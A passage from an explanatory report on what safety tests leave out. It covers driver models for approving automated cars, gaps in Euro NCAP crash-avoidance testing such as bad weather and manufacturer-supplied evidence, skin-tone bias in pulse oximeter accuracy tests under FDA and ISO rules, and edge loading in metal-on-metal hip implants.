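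The current version of the regulation includes the FSM as an alternative to the careful driver. In the 60 and 40 km/h example, with the regulation's values, the FSM driver starts to brake gently at a gap of about 42 metres, once the sideways check signals a risk. Its braking reaches 4 m/s², which the regulation treats as comfortable, at about 29 metres. The careful driver doesn't start braking until the gap is about 11 metres, and by then the FSM driver may have removed most of the speed difference.

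In the simulations by Mattas and colleagues, both RSS and the FSM prevented crashes that the careful driver did not, mainly when the other car was far ahead and drifted in slowly. RSS also caused crashes when the other car was close and moved over slowly. The RSS driver braked and got hit, although it would have passed safely at a steady speed.

The choice of model matters a great deal. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) ran all four models on situations from the same German recordings. They repeated each situation ten times, with the time gap to the other car ranging from 2 seconds down to 0.2. The table gives the number of simulated collisions.

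| Situation | Simulations | Binding formula | Careful driver | RSS | FSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 3,620 | 349 | 538 | 266 | 387 |
| Cut-out | 8,190 | 195 | 65 | 21 | 23 |
| Car ahead brakes | 4,820 | 2,202 | 1,303 | 6 | 15 |

A manufacturer judged against the careful driver would be excused for twice as many cut-in crashes as one judged against RSS. When the car ahead braked, the careful driver crashed in 27 percent of the simulations and the FSM driver in 0.3 percent. The careful driver starts braking too late because its model does not account for how hard the car ahead is braking. Many of the simulated time gaps were artificially short, so the results are not real crash rates. The annex assumes a 2-second gap, at which its driver can avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes at up to 1 g. The binding formula's results in the last two rows deserve little weight, because the regulation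 uses that formula only for cut-ins.

Results also depend on how the simulation describes the other car. The regulation reduces a cut-in to a few numbers and assumes a constant forward speed. When de Gelder and Op den Camp compared such simplified versions with the recorded movements, they found that simplifying added some crashes and removed others. Including the other car's average acceleration generally brought the cut-in results closer to the recordings. When the car ahead braked, the regulation's simplification missed many of the failures. The researchers recommend requiring manufacturers to justify the simplification they use.

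### A check against real near-crashes

The German recordings contain no crashes, so they are little help in judging how the models perform in an emergency. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) used 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded the daily driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, another car cut in and the driver braked just in time. The researchers reconstructed the events and replaced the driver's braking with the response of the careful-driver model or the FSM. If the driver had not reacted at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

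The careful driver model braked in 34 of the events. In 27 of them it braked later than the real driver, by a median of half a second. It crashed three times. The regulation would class those crashes as unpreventable, but the real drivers avoided them. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, and the model takes the same time to react however sudden the movement is. The FSM never crashed. It braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers, but in five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away.

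Three crashes is a small number, and the sample somewhat favours the humans because it includes only events in which they avoided a crash. That bias is probably small, since only 3 of the 685 cut-ins from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. Two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were about as careful as the average driver or less so, so a model of a competent and careful driver should have done at least as well.

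The FSM has the opposite problem. A model that brakes whenever a car in the next lane wobbles can class a crash as preventable when no human would have reacted in time. This is the safer error, especially if machines can meet the stricter standard. But manufacturers may then build cars that brake too readily, which is unpleasant for passengers and can endanger the traffic behind.

### The 2026 rules

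On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). An automated system must still drive at least as well as a competent human, UN News (2026) reports, but the manufacturer now has to support this with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, show that their simulation tools are credible, record safety data in the car and report on its performance after sale. A parallel global technical regulation requires virtual, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

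This moves the rules towards an approach that Mattas and colleagues described in 2022, in which the regulator sets an overall safety target and the developer must provide convincing evidence that the car meets it. They thought this approach was the most desirable for policymakers but very difficult for a developer to satisfy. A formula like the one in Regulation No. 157 is much easier to check, but passing it is weak evidence of how many accidents a car will have.

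There is also no settled way to compare a system with a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs lists "competent and careful driver assessments" among topics for further work on the rules. The reports made after cars are sold may matter more than the choice of driver model, because they cover crashes whether or not a simulated driver could have avoided them. If regulators collect these reports consistently, they could use them to estimate how often automated cars fail outside the tested situations.

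## What do Euro NCAP's crash-avoidance tests leave out today?

Euro NCAP drives real cars at foam dummies on a track, so it has to fix the road surface, the light and everything the sensors might see, whereas a simulation can set any weather. Its frontal collision tests cover a car about to hit another car, a motorcyclist, a cyclist or a pedestrian. They carry 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, according to Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen (2025), in *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment*. Lane departures and low-speed collisions carry 20 points each.

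### A dry track with nothing on it

The frontal collision protocol, in its version of July 2026, sets the following conditions. It states a reason for fewer than half of them.

| Condition | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Dry surface with good grip (a braking coefficient of at least 0.9) | None |
| Air temperature between 5 and 40 °C | None |
| No rain or snow, and visibility of more than 1 km | None |
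| Even daylight above 2,000 lux, without strong shadows | None |
| No driving towards or away from direct sun | None |
| No bridges, gantries or signs over the track | None |
| Wind below 10 m/s | Wind disturbs the car and the dummy |
| No manhole covers, reflective studs, large dips or cracks near the path | Abnormal sensor readings |
| No stray vehicles, objects or people near the path | Abnormal sensor readings |
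| No shiny surfaces or vehicle-like shapes in the background | Abnormal sensor readings |

Some of the other restrictions probably exist because grip and light would otherwise vary from one test day to the next, and testers can't control cloud cover the way they control steering. A robot steers the car because a human driver never makes the same lane change twice, an engineer at the test laboratory HORIBA MIRA told Auto Express in *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*.

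Euro NCAP's sun rule is broader than the one in Standard No. 127 because it bars driving towards or away from direct sun, however high the sun is.

"Abnormal sensor readings" is a less satisfying reason for excluding metal covers from the test road. The covers can reflect radar, so a laboratory measuring how a car brakes for a pedestrian has good grounds to keep them away. But manhole covers are common on streets, and a car whose sensors misread them has a fault its owner would like to know about. NHTSA tests for a similar fault with its steel plate.

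The test car is also in ideal condition. It is new and has new tyres of the original make, so the test doesn't cover worn tyres. If the manufacturer asks, the laboratory first drives the car for up to 100 km to calibrate the sensors.

### The grid of speeds and impact points

Within these conditions the tests cover many cases, which Euro NCAP sets out in a grid for each scenario. The rows are usually the car's speeds and the columns impact locations, meaning the point on the car's front where the other road user would strike if nobody braked. A location of 50 percent is the middle of the car. In rear-end scenarios the locations run from -25 to 125 percent. At either extreme, the centre of the other car is beyond the edge of the tested one, so only their corners would meet.

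Each cell of the grid is coloured according to the test result. When a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h, the cell is green if the car stops in time, yellow if it hits the vehicle at up to 10 km/h, orange at up to 20, brown at up to 30, and red above that. Green earns the cell's full value, yellow 75% of it, orange 50%, brown 25%, and red nothing. In scenarios where the car turns or another vehicle crosses its path, the car scores only if it avoids the collision completely.

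The Standard Range contains the basic cells and is worth 48 of the 60 points. The Extended Range contains harder cells, such as those with higher speeds or small overlaps, and is worth 6. Any colour except red earns full credit for an Extended Range cell, but a car gets nothing for a scenario's Extended Range unless it earns credit in at least half of the cells. The last 6 points are for the robustness layers, the controlled variations that Euro NCAP introduced in 2026.

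No laboratory could run every cell, so the manufacturer predicts a colour for each one, and Euro NCAP checks three to five Standard Range cells and two Extended Range cells, picked at random, in each scenario. That comes to about 130 track tests for a car whose maker claims points in every scenario. If a car falls short of its maker's predictions in one cell in ten, it has a 73 percent chance of passing three random tests in one scenario, but almost no chance of passing all 79 random tests in the Standard Range. Random checks therefore make exaggeration risky, even though the laboratory tests only a small part of the grid.

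The manufacturer may base its predictions on simulations that meet Euro NCAP's criteria or make them without such simulations. A manufacturer whose car passes only one of three Standard Range tests keeps a third of the predicted points if it ran the simulations and none if it did not.

Euro NCAP doesn't normally run some cells on the track because the test would be dangerous or the platform that carries the dummy can't go fast enough. These include rear-end tests with a braking car ahead at more than 100 km/h, turning and crossing tests with another vehicle at more than 60 km/h, and all head-on collisions. The manufacturer supplies simulations or its own track data for a random selection of these cells, and Euro NCAP reserves the right to test them physically. The two head-on scenarios are worth 5 points, a twelfth of the frontal collision score, and Euro NCAP normally relies on the manufacturer's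 evidence for them.

The test grid includes no scenarios in which a car approaches a crossing pedestrian or cyclist at more than 60 km/h, which leaves out faster rural roads. In the Standard Range, the only night scenarios involve pedestrians. Night scenarios with cars, motorcycles and bicycles are left to the robustness layers.

### Which variations a laboratory checks

There are 13 layers, though no scenario uses all of them.

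| Layer | Example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A human steers and controls the speed | Laboratory, at random |
| Target speed | A pedestrian at 8 km/h instead of 5 | Laboratory, at random |
| Target acceleration | The car ahead brakes harder | Laboratory, at random |
| Starting position | A pedestrian sets off closer to the car's path | Laboratory, at random |
| Heading | A pedestrian crosses at an angle | Laboratory, at random |
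| Darkness | A cyclist with lights at 1 lux | Manufacturer; laboratory on request |
| Headlamp glare | A stopped car faces the tested one at night | Manufacturer; laboratory on request |
| Clutter | A lamp post or bin beside the crossing | Manufacturer; laboratory on request |
| Obstruction | Parked vehicles in a different order | Manufacturer; laboratory on request |
| Target type | A van instead of a car | Manufacturer only |
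| Target appearance | Unusual colours or clothing | Manufacturer only |
| Bad weather | Rain, fog, or dirt, ice or moisture | Manufacturer only |
| Sun glare | Low sun | Manufacturer only |

The first five layers concern how the system decides and reacts. For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly picks one of the layers the manufacturer has claimed, and the laboratory runs the Standard Range tests with that variation. In the driver input layer, a person takes over from the robot about four seconds before the expected collision. The driver has to hold the wheel naturally without reacting to the dummy, and the protocol suggests that the driver look at a phone.

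A car passes a harder variation, or layer, such as the faster pedestrian, if its result is any colour except red. If it falls below the required result, the laboratory repeats the test without the layer, and the car keeps its Standard Range points. A car that fails with a faster pedestrian in one nearside crossing scenario loses 0.0125 points out of 60. If it fails the same layer in a second pedestrian scenario, it loses that layer for all pedestrian scenarios, a loss of about 0.08 points, which may be less than a driver would expect.

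The other eight layers concern what the sensors can perceive. Four of them can be tested on a track, and Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes set-ups for three in detail. In one, a lamp post 23 centimetres thick stands 2.5 metres to the side of the car's centreline and 1 to 1.5 metres before the pedestrian's path. Clutter alone has 18 such arrangements, with bins, bollards, parked bicycles and bystanders. But laboratories run them only when Euro NCAP's secretariat asks. The document has no set-up for rain, fog or sun.

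The effect of a target's appearance is hard to test on a track. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues point out in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that car sensors learn to recognise real people and vehicles, while laboratories use dummies. The standard dummies have the right look and radar reflection, but if a tester changes a dummy's shape or clothes and the car ignores it, the car might still detect a real person who looked the same. Recordings of real pedestrians are therefore better evidence in principle.

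### Three short clips

A manufacturer submits field data for the perception layers, mainly from driving on public roads. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has sections on the sensors, methods, distance driven and results. For each layer and each kind of road user, the manufacturer must also provide at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, in which the system classifies the road user correctly. There are four kinds of road user in frontal collisions, so the visual evidence for bad weather can consist of 12 clips totalling a minute or less.

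The form has fields for detection rate, classification accuracy and false alarm rate. Those figures would come close to a failure rate outside the track tests, at least for detection. But Euro NCAP sets no minimum for them, doesn't compare manufacturers by them, and accepts other evidence if a company considers them commercially sensitive. The form also has rows for clear and cloudy skies, and for dry, wet and snowy roads, but none for rain or fog. It doesn't require a clip for each of rain, fog and a dirty sensor.

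A manufacturer that chooses its own clips can make a weak system look good. If a car recognised pedestrians in only one of every ten encounters in the rain, its maker would need about 30 encounters to find three successful ones. An examiner might still notice the weakness in the rest of the submission, because the form is used to judge whether the company made a reasonable effort to validate its system. But that judgment is about the company's engineering process and doesn't give buyers a measure of how the car performs.

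Euro NCAP also accepts some loss of performance in bad conditions, as long as the function doesn't fail altogether and the manufacturer can explain the loss. The manufacturer must also declare that the car's strategy for avoiding a collision is the same as in the track tests. This rules out a system that detects a pedestrian in the rain but is designed to brake less.

However, a car can detect a pedestrian and still not stop in time. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h on the dry test track brakes just early enough to stop behind a stationary vehicle. If a wet road halves the grip and the car starts to brake at the same point, it hits the vehicle at about 42 km/h. On the track, that result would be rated red and score no points. In the field data, it could still count as a success because the system detected the vehicle and didn't change its strategy.

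How well a car copes with darkness may depend on its sensors. Perez and colleagues fitted a production camera and a production radar to a saloon and compared their readings in standard tests with readings under several of the layers. At night the camera detected the other vehicle much less often and misjudged its distance and speed more, while the radar's performance hardly changed. This is consistent with NHTSA's finding that whole cars brake for a stopped vehicle about as well in the dark as in daylight, if the radar makes up for the camera. They left weather for future work but expect from earlier research that it will affect perception significantly.

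### How many points bad weather is worth

A car can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it has at least half of the Standard Range points there. Palao and colleagues explain that robustness should not compensate for a poor basic system. When another car crosses the tested car's path, for example, the Standard Range is worth 6 points, so the tested car needs 3 of them before it can earn any of the 0.75 robustness points. This is sensible, since a system that rarely brakes in clear weather should not earn credit for performing equally badly in fog. But Standard Range points do not depend on robustness, so a car can earn all of them without any evidence that its system works in fog.

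Above that threshold the layers in a scenario count equally:

points for one layer = robustness points in the scenario / number of applicable layers

Bad weather applies to every scenario, so adding up its share in each gives its total value.

| Scenario | Robustness points | Layers | Share for bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car or motorcycle ahead | 0.30 | 8 | 0.038 |
| Slower car ahead | 0.30 | 7 | 0.043 |
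| Braking car or motorcycle ahead | 0.40 | 9 | 0.044 |
| Head-on collision with a car | 0.50 | 6 | 0.083 |
| Turning across an oncoming car or motorcycle | 1.00 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Crossing car or motorcycle | 1.50 | 8 | 0.188 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist going the same way | 0.50 | 7 | 0.071 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist at a turn | 0.50 | 9 | 0.056 |
| Crossing pedestrian or cyclist | 1.00 | 10 | 0.100 |
| **Total** | **6.00** | | **0.748** |

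Rain, fog and dirty or icy sensors together account for 0.75 of the 60 points, or 1.25 percent. In the United States, 14 percent of fatal rear-end crashes happened in weather that was neither clear nor cloudy. The right weight for Europe can't be derived from that American figure, but it is much larger than the 1.25 percent of points that Euro NCAP assigns.

Sun glare applies to the same scenarios and is also worth 0.75 points, as are target type and target appearance. No laboratory checks these four layers, which make up half of the 6 robustness points. Layers that a laboratory may check on request add about 1.3 points, including 0.66 for darkness. Only the remaining 1.7 points depend on layers that Euro NCAP routinely draws for track tests.

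A car could still reach 99.25 of the 100 crash avoidance points if its maker claimed nothing for bad weather in the frontal tests. It could reach 94 without any of the 6 robustness points, and it needs 80 for five stars. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can get a moderate to good overall rating.

The low weight for bad weather has one advantage, which is that it limits how much a car's star rating depends on the manufacturer's own recordings, currently the only evidence. If weather were worth 10 points, a company with well-chosen clips could outscore one with a better car. Euro NCAP would do better to find an independent check before raising the weight.

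### From four test cases to 77 cells

The tests before 2026 left out far more than today's do. Palao and colleagues give the example of a car following another that brakes. The old test used one speed combination and one impact location, with two following distances and two rates of braking, which made four test cases. The grid now has 11 speed combinations, from 30 to 130 km/h, and seven impact locations, which make 77 cells. A laboratory will normally run only five of these, but engineers have to allow for any of them.

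The change gives less weight to variations in following distance and braking rate. The grid uses a single value for each, and the variations have become robustness layers. Each of those layers is worth 0.02 points in this scenario, so a car that copes only with the standard distance and braking loses very little of its score.

The low-speed tests have no robustness layers yet. They cover situations such as reversing towards a child, opening a door in front of a cyclist and pressing the accelerator by mistake. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) also requires a dry track, clear air and no direct sun ahead or behind, unless a test specifies otherwise. Euro NCAP widened the range of speeds and positions in these tests for 2026, but cars will earn no points in them for performance in bad weather until it adds the layers in 2029.

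### The case for going slowly

Euro NCAP defends this gradual approach mostly on practical grounds. More variation means more tests, and Euro NCAP assessed over 120 vehicles in 2025. It also can't add a variation until laboratories can reproduce it. Palao and colleagues want to give manufacturers a predictable timetable and to learn from three years of results before going further. They expect robustness to carry more weight in later protocols.

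This is a good argument for postponing a track test in rain, but a weaker one for postponing tests of layers such as clutter and headlamp glare, for which exact set-ups already exist. Laboratories could draw one of those set-ups at random, as they do with target speed, though this would require some extra runs. Euro NCAP's early trials on four cars suggest that this would reveal weaknesses.

The main drawback is that some perception layers rely on manufacturers' evidence, and Palao and colleagues write that this makes the programme "not fully independent" for those parts of the assessment. They call the arrangement transitional and say that work is under way to reduce the dependence.

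Euro NCAP plans to move further from fixed test points for 2029. Smy writes in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* that Van Ratingen told reporters Euro NCAP would define a range of speeds and configurations, then test whatever it found interesting within that range. Palao and colleagues expect to combine such ranges with changes in light and weather, and to rely more on simulation, including artificial scenes. Euro NCAP also wants to check robustness by driving on public roads. It already checks speed limit displays this way, with 2,000 km of driving in several European countries.

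Euro NCAP's own staff could test cars on public roads in real rain and low sun. They can't stage an imminent collision with a real pedestrian, so a road test can show whether the car detects people in the rain and how often it brakes unnecessarily, but not whether it would stop in time. Euro NCAP would still need a wet track or a simulation it trusts to test that. Any changes it introduces in 2029 will also take years to apply to every new car on sale, because ratings are valid for six years. A car that earns five stars at the end of 2028 can keep them until the end of 2034, even if nobody but its maker has checked how it brakes in the rain.

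## Which patients and uses do medical device tests leave out?

Medical testers cannot deprive a sick patient of oxygen to see whether a monitor detects it, just as Euro NCAP cannot stage a collision with a real pedestrian. Makers of pulse oximeters therefore test them on healthy adults, although hospitals rely on them most for seriously ill patients.

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger or another thin part of the body. Oxygenated blood absorbs more infrared light and less red light than deoxygenated blood. The device picks out the part of each signal that varies with the heartbeat, which comes from arterial blood. It then compares the red and infrared signals to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen.

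Skin pigment absorbs light too, but it doesn't pulse, so in principle its effect cancels out. In practice this correction appears insufficient, according to the FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers. One possible reason is that pigment absorbs shorter red wavelengths more strongly than longer ones, so the light reaching the blood would differ slightly in colour from the light the manufacturer calibrated for.

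### The test on healthy volunteers

In the laboratory test, volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while their saturation falls in steps from nearly 100 percent to about 70 percent. At each step, the testers wait for a stable level, note the oximeter's reading and draw blood from a tube in an artery. A laboratory instrument measures the true saturation of the blood. The main result is the root mean square error, known as Arms:

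Arms = √ (average of (oximeter reading − blood value)²)

If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, an Arms of 3 means about two thirds of readings are within 3 percentage points of the blood value and 95 percent are within 6.

Testers have a good ethical reason to leave out ill people, since healthy adults can tolerate a short time at 70 percent oxygen saturation and a patient with pneumonia might not. Testing healthy volunteers also produces readings across the whole range, whereas a hospital sees few patients at the bottom of it. But doctors use oximeters to treat sepsis, cardiac arrest and respiratory failure, often in patients taking drugs that alter blood flow to the fingers. The FDA says that inferring a device's accuracy in such patients from results in healthy people remains a challenge.

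The agency clears prescription oximeters to measure oxygen saturation. As of early 2024, it had cleared none to diagnose low blood oxygen, although doctors routinely use them to detect it.

*Pulse Oximeters* (2013), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, recommended at least 10 volunteers and 200 pairs of readings. At least two volunteers, or 15 percent if that was more, were to be "darkly pigmented". The agency based this share on census figures for race, not on the range of skin tones in the population.

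The Lancet Global Health Commission on medical oxygen security points out in *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access* that the guidance did not define dark skin either, which left room for subjective and probably biased judgments. Most manufacturers sorted volunteers into two or three groups, such as light, medium and dark. Others used the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. The Commission adds that two people are too few to detect a difference due to skin tone.

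### How a pooled error hides a group

Testers calculate Arms from all readings of all volunteers together. Suppose 80 percent of readings come from people for whom the device has an error of 1.5 points, and 20 percent from people for whom it has an error of 5. The pooled error is

√ (0.8 × 1.5² + 0.2 × 5²) = √6.8 = 2.6

The 2013 limit for finger clips is 3, so the device passes, although it would fail badly if testers judged the second group alone. Whether it passes depends on how many readings come from that group.

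| Share of readings with the 5-point error | Pooled error | Result with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.4 | Pass |
| 20% | 2.6 | Pass |
| 25% | 2.8 | Pass |
| 33% | 3.1 | Fail |

More volunteers with dark skin would therefore help, but even a quarter of the sample is not enough to make this device fail.

Apart from the problem of pooling, Arms also combines bias, the average amount by which a device reads too high or too low, with scatter, the spread of errors around that average. For a single group, Arms² = bias² + scatter². If a device has a scatter of 2 points and reads 1.5 points too high on average for a fifth of volunteers but is unbiased for the rest, the bias raises its pooled Arms only from 2.0 to 2.1. Even if every volunteer belonged to the affected group, Arms would be 2.5 and the device would pass.

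A bias of 1.5 points hardly affects the test result, but it matters near a treatment threshold. Suppose this device reads 92 percent and the true values are spread around the corrected reading in a bell curve. The chance that the patient is really below 88 percent, and so a missed case, is about 2 percent without the bias and 11 percent with it.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of the oximeters that NHS England supplied to Covid-19 patients at home, also reports that Arms is insensitive to differences by skin tone that could matter clinically.

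### Low oxygen that the oximeter missed

Hospitals can check oximeters on the patients the laboratory test leaves out, because doctors often draw arterial blood from very ill people anyway. Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, used records of these blood tests from the University of Michigan's hospital and from intensive care units at 178 other hospitals. They paired each blood result with an oximeter reading taken within 10 minutes. They then counted how often the blood value was below 88 percent when the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent, a range that would reassure most doctors.

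| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 other hospitals | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

The oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The 2013 test could not have shown this, because it gave no separate result for people with dark skin and included no ill people.

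The FDA lists several reasons for caution about evidence from hospital records. A patient's oxygen saturation can change in 10 minutes, especially during treatment. Race is a poor substitute for skin tone, which hospitals don't record. The groups may differ in how sick they are, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find a difference. The delay between readings should add errors for both groups, so it doesn't easily explain a threefold gap. Differences in illness are a more serious objection. If low oxygen were more common among the Black patients, the oximeter would miss more cases among them even if it were equally accurate for everyone.

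Studies that directly measure the bias partly answer this objection. The agency's briefing describes a review of 32 studies (Shi et al., 2022), which found that oximeters read on average about 1.5 points too high in Black patients and 1.1 points too high in people with dark skin. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate to low. They also noted that the devices still met international accuracy limits, as expected from how Arms is calculated.

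Two studies suggest that oximeter bias affects care. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) examined Covid-19 patients at five American hospitals, where a saturation of 94 percent or less made a patient eligible for certain drugs. They used patients with both oximeter and blood measurements to estimate the true saturation of those with only oximeter readings. By that estimate, doctors recognised eligible Black patients at a rate 29 percent lower than eligible white patients, and Hispanic patients at a rate 23 percent lower. Gottlieb and colleagues (2022) studied 3,069 intensive care patients in Boston and found that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received less extra oxygen than white patients with the same blood values. Differences in oximeter error statistically accounted for the gap. Both studies were observational, and neither shows how many patients died because of a wrong reading.

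Reports of device problems were much less informative. Between 2000 and October 2023, the FDA received 12,248 reports about prescription oximeters. When its staff searched them for the word "skin" and for deaths, they found only 101 that concerned inaccurate readings. This is not surprising, since a doctor who sees a reading of 94 percent will usually think the patient is doing well and have no reason to suspect a fault.

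### When two hard cases occur together

Skin tone and illness may also worsen each other's effects. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found in a study the FDA cites that the racial difference in accuracy appears when the pulse signal is weak. Poor circulation, which is common in very ill patients, weakens the signal. If that finding holds generally, a test on healthy volunteers, most of whom have a strong pulse, will understate the problem no matter how many of them have dark skin.

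Researchers have rarely studied how well oximeters work in patients who have both poor circulation and darker skin. Poorzargar and colleagues (2022) reviewed 22 studies of oximeters in patients with poor circulation and concluded that most models were accurate. Only one of those studies took account of skin tone, by excluding people with darker skin.

A device could also withhold its reading when the pulse signal is too weak, which the FDA lists among the simpler ways to reduce the bias. Patients with the worst circulation would then get fewer readings. This is inconvenient, but a blank display at least prompts a nurse to try another finger or take a blood sample.

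### The 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, published in January 2025, change both the group of volunteers and the way testers judge the results.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| Pairs of readings | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Skin tone | Two people or 15% darkly pigmented | At least 25% in each of three groups |
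| How testers assess skin tone | Not specified | A 10-shade chart and a colour meter |
| Limit on Arms | 3 or 3.5, depending on the sensor | 3 for every sensor, with statistical confidence |
| Limit on the difference in bias between groups | None | 1.5 points above 85% saturation, 3.5 points from 70 to 85% |
| Health of adult volunteers | Healthy | Healthy |

The limit on differences in bias is the most important change. Without it, the device in the example above, which reads 1.5 points too high for some people, would pass however many volunteers were tested. The draft also tells manufacturers to keep every enrolled volunteer in the analysis, even if some of their readings are missing or invalid. This prevents a company from improving its result by dropping awkward cases afterwards, though the company still has to decide how to treat the missing or invalid readings.

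The new limits compare average errors, so they would still not detect a device that is right on average for people with dark skin but whose readings scatter widely around the true value. If its scatter were 5 points for a quarter of the readings and 1.5 points for the rest, its pooled Arms would be 2.8, just under the limit of 3. It might then fail only because the agency wants statistical confidence that the true figure is below the limit.

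A difference in bias of less than 1.5 points still matters. A bias of 1 point raises the chance that a patient with a reading of 92 percent is really below 88 percent from about 2 percent to 7 percent. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* argues that the draft only partly solves the problems the study found.

The draft also recommends excluding volunteers with uneven skin tone at the sensor or on the forehead, whom the 2013 guidance did not mention. This makes sense for measurement, since testers could not assign such a person to one shade, but people with patchy skin also need oximeters. For oximeters labeled for use with poor circulation, the draft suggests an electronic device that imitates a weak pulse. Such a simulator can show how the oximeter handles a faint signal, but not how that signal interacts with real skin and illness.

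The main practical objection to the draft is its cost. A manufacturer would need 15 times as many volunteers as before, each with a tube in an artery, including enough people at both ends of the skin tone range. The expense is easiest to justify for a new sensor that millions of patients may use and hardest for a small change to an old one. The FDA makes some allowance for this by not always requiring a new clinical study when a change does not affect the light path, the signal processing or the formula that converts the signal into a reading. For devices already on the market, hospital data can sometimes serve as evidence that they work equally well across skin tones.

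Hospital data would also cover the ill patients whom the laboratory test leaves out. These data could not replace the laboratory test, because doctors don't take blood at planned saturation levels, but a manufacturer could collect simultaneous sensor and blood readings from patients who already have a tube in an artery. The draft recommends something similar for newborns, whose small fingers and feet fit sensors differently. Extending this to very ill adults would require more work from hospitals, but it would not require lowering any patient's oxygen.

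### Where the rules stand at the end of 2026

The FDA has still not finished the draft, so the 2013 guidance remains its official advice almost six years after the Michigan study. In the agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the oximeter guidance appeared only on a list of documents under construction. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency made it a second-tier priority for the following 12 months. Neither the draft nor the 2013 guidance is binding, but a company that departs from the agency's advice has to convince it by other means.

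The international standard for pulse oximeters has changed faster. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the third edition of ISO 80601-2-61, came out in April. It requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones, lowers the maximum allowed error (Arms) and makes manufacturers determine how bias varies with skin pigment. It still defines the laboratory study as a study of healthy adults. Its introduction describes the requirements as achievable within the limits of existing technology. NHTSA similarly requires that a working design exist before a case can enter its ratings.

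A 2025 draft of the ISO standard called for at least 24 volunteers, with six from the three darkest shades of the chart and six from the lightest, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. If the published edition kept those numbers, its test is far smaller than the one the American agency proposes. The difference affects what each test can detect. Suppose a device's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1 point. The uncertainty in the difference between two groups of *n₁* and *n₂* people is then roughly

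± 2 × √ (1/*n₁* + 1/*n₂*) points

| Minimum sample | People compared | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, 2013 | 2 and 8 | ±1.6 points |
| Draft ISO standard, 2025 | 6 and 6 | ±1.2 points |
| FDA draft, 2025 | 38 and 38 | ±0.5 points |

With two dark-skinned volunteers, testers could mistake even a true bias of 1.5 points for chance. With six in each group, they could detect such a bias but could rarely prove that a device stays within a 1.5-point limit. They can do both with the larger sample, which is a good reason to accept its cost.

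Some manufacturers already promote their devices as accurate for everyone. A Philips finger sensor that the FDA cleared in 2026 has an Arms of 1.6 percent across diverse skin tones, according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026). A pooled figure that low limits how badly the device can perform for any large group. If a quarter of the readings came from people with dark skin, the Arms for that group could not exceed 1.6 / √0.25, or 3.2 points, even if the device were perfect for everyone else. But a buyer would learn more from the bias in each group.

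### A hip tested in the right position

In a metal-on-metal hip implant, a metal ball turns in a metal cup that a surgeon fixes in the pelvis. The standard test reproduced only normal walking with a well-placed cup. Under the ISO 14242 series of standards, a machine loads and rotates the joint through millions of simulated steps in a fluid that stands in for the body's lubricant. When the cup is well placed, the ball presses on the inside of the cup, well away from the rim, and a thin film of fluid helps keep the metal surfaces apart.

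Surgeons don't always achieve that position. If the cup is too steep, the ball presses near the rim, the load falls on a smaller area and the film can break down. The metal then wears much faster and sheds particles that can damage the surrounding tissue. Seen from the front, the geometry is simple:

distance to the rim = half the cup's arc − tilt of the cup + angle of the load

For a cup that forms a complete half sphere, half the arc is 90 degrees. If the cup is tilted 45 degrees and the load leans 10 degrees towards the middle of the body, the centre of pressure is 55 degrees from the rim. A tilt of 60 degrees reduces this margin to 40 degrees. If the cup is also shallower, with a half arc of 80 degrees, the margin falls to 30. Making a cup 10 degrees shallower on each side therefore reduces the margin as much as placing it 10 degrees too steeply.

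This mattered for the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Its cup was shallower than a half sphere, which left surgeons less room for error. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after records of joint replacements showed that unusually many patients needed a second operation within a few years. Steep cups and contact at the rim were one important cause of these failures, but some of the total hip replacements also wore where the ball joined the stem. ISO later added a test with edge contact to the series.

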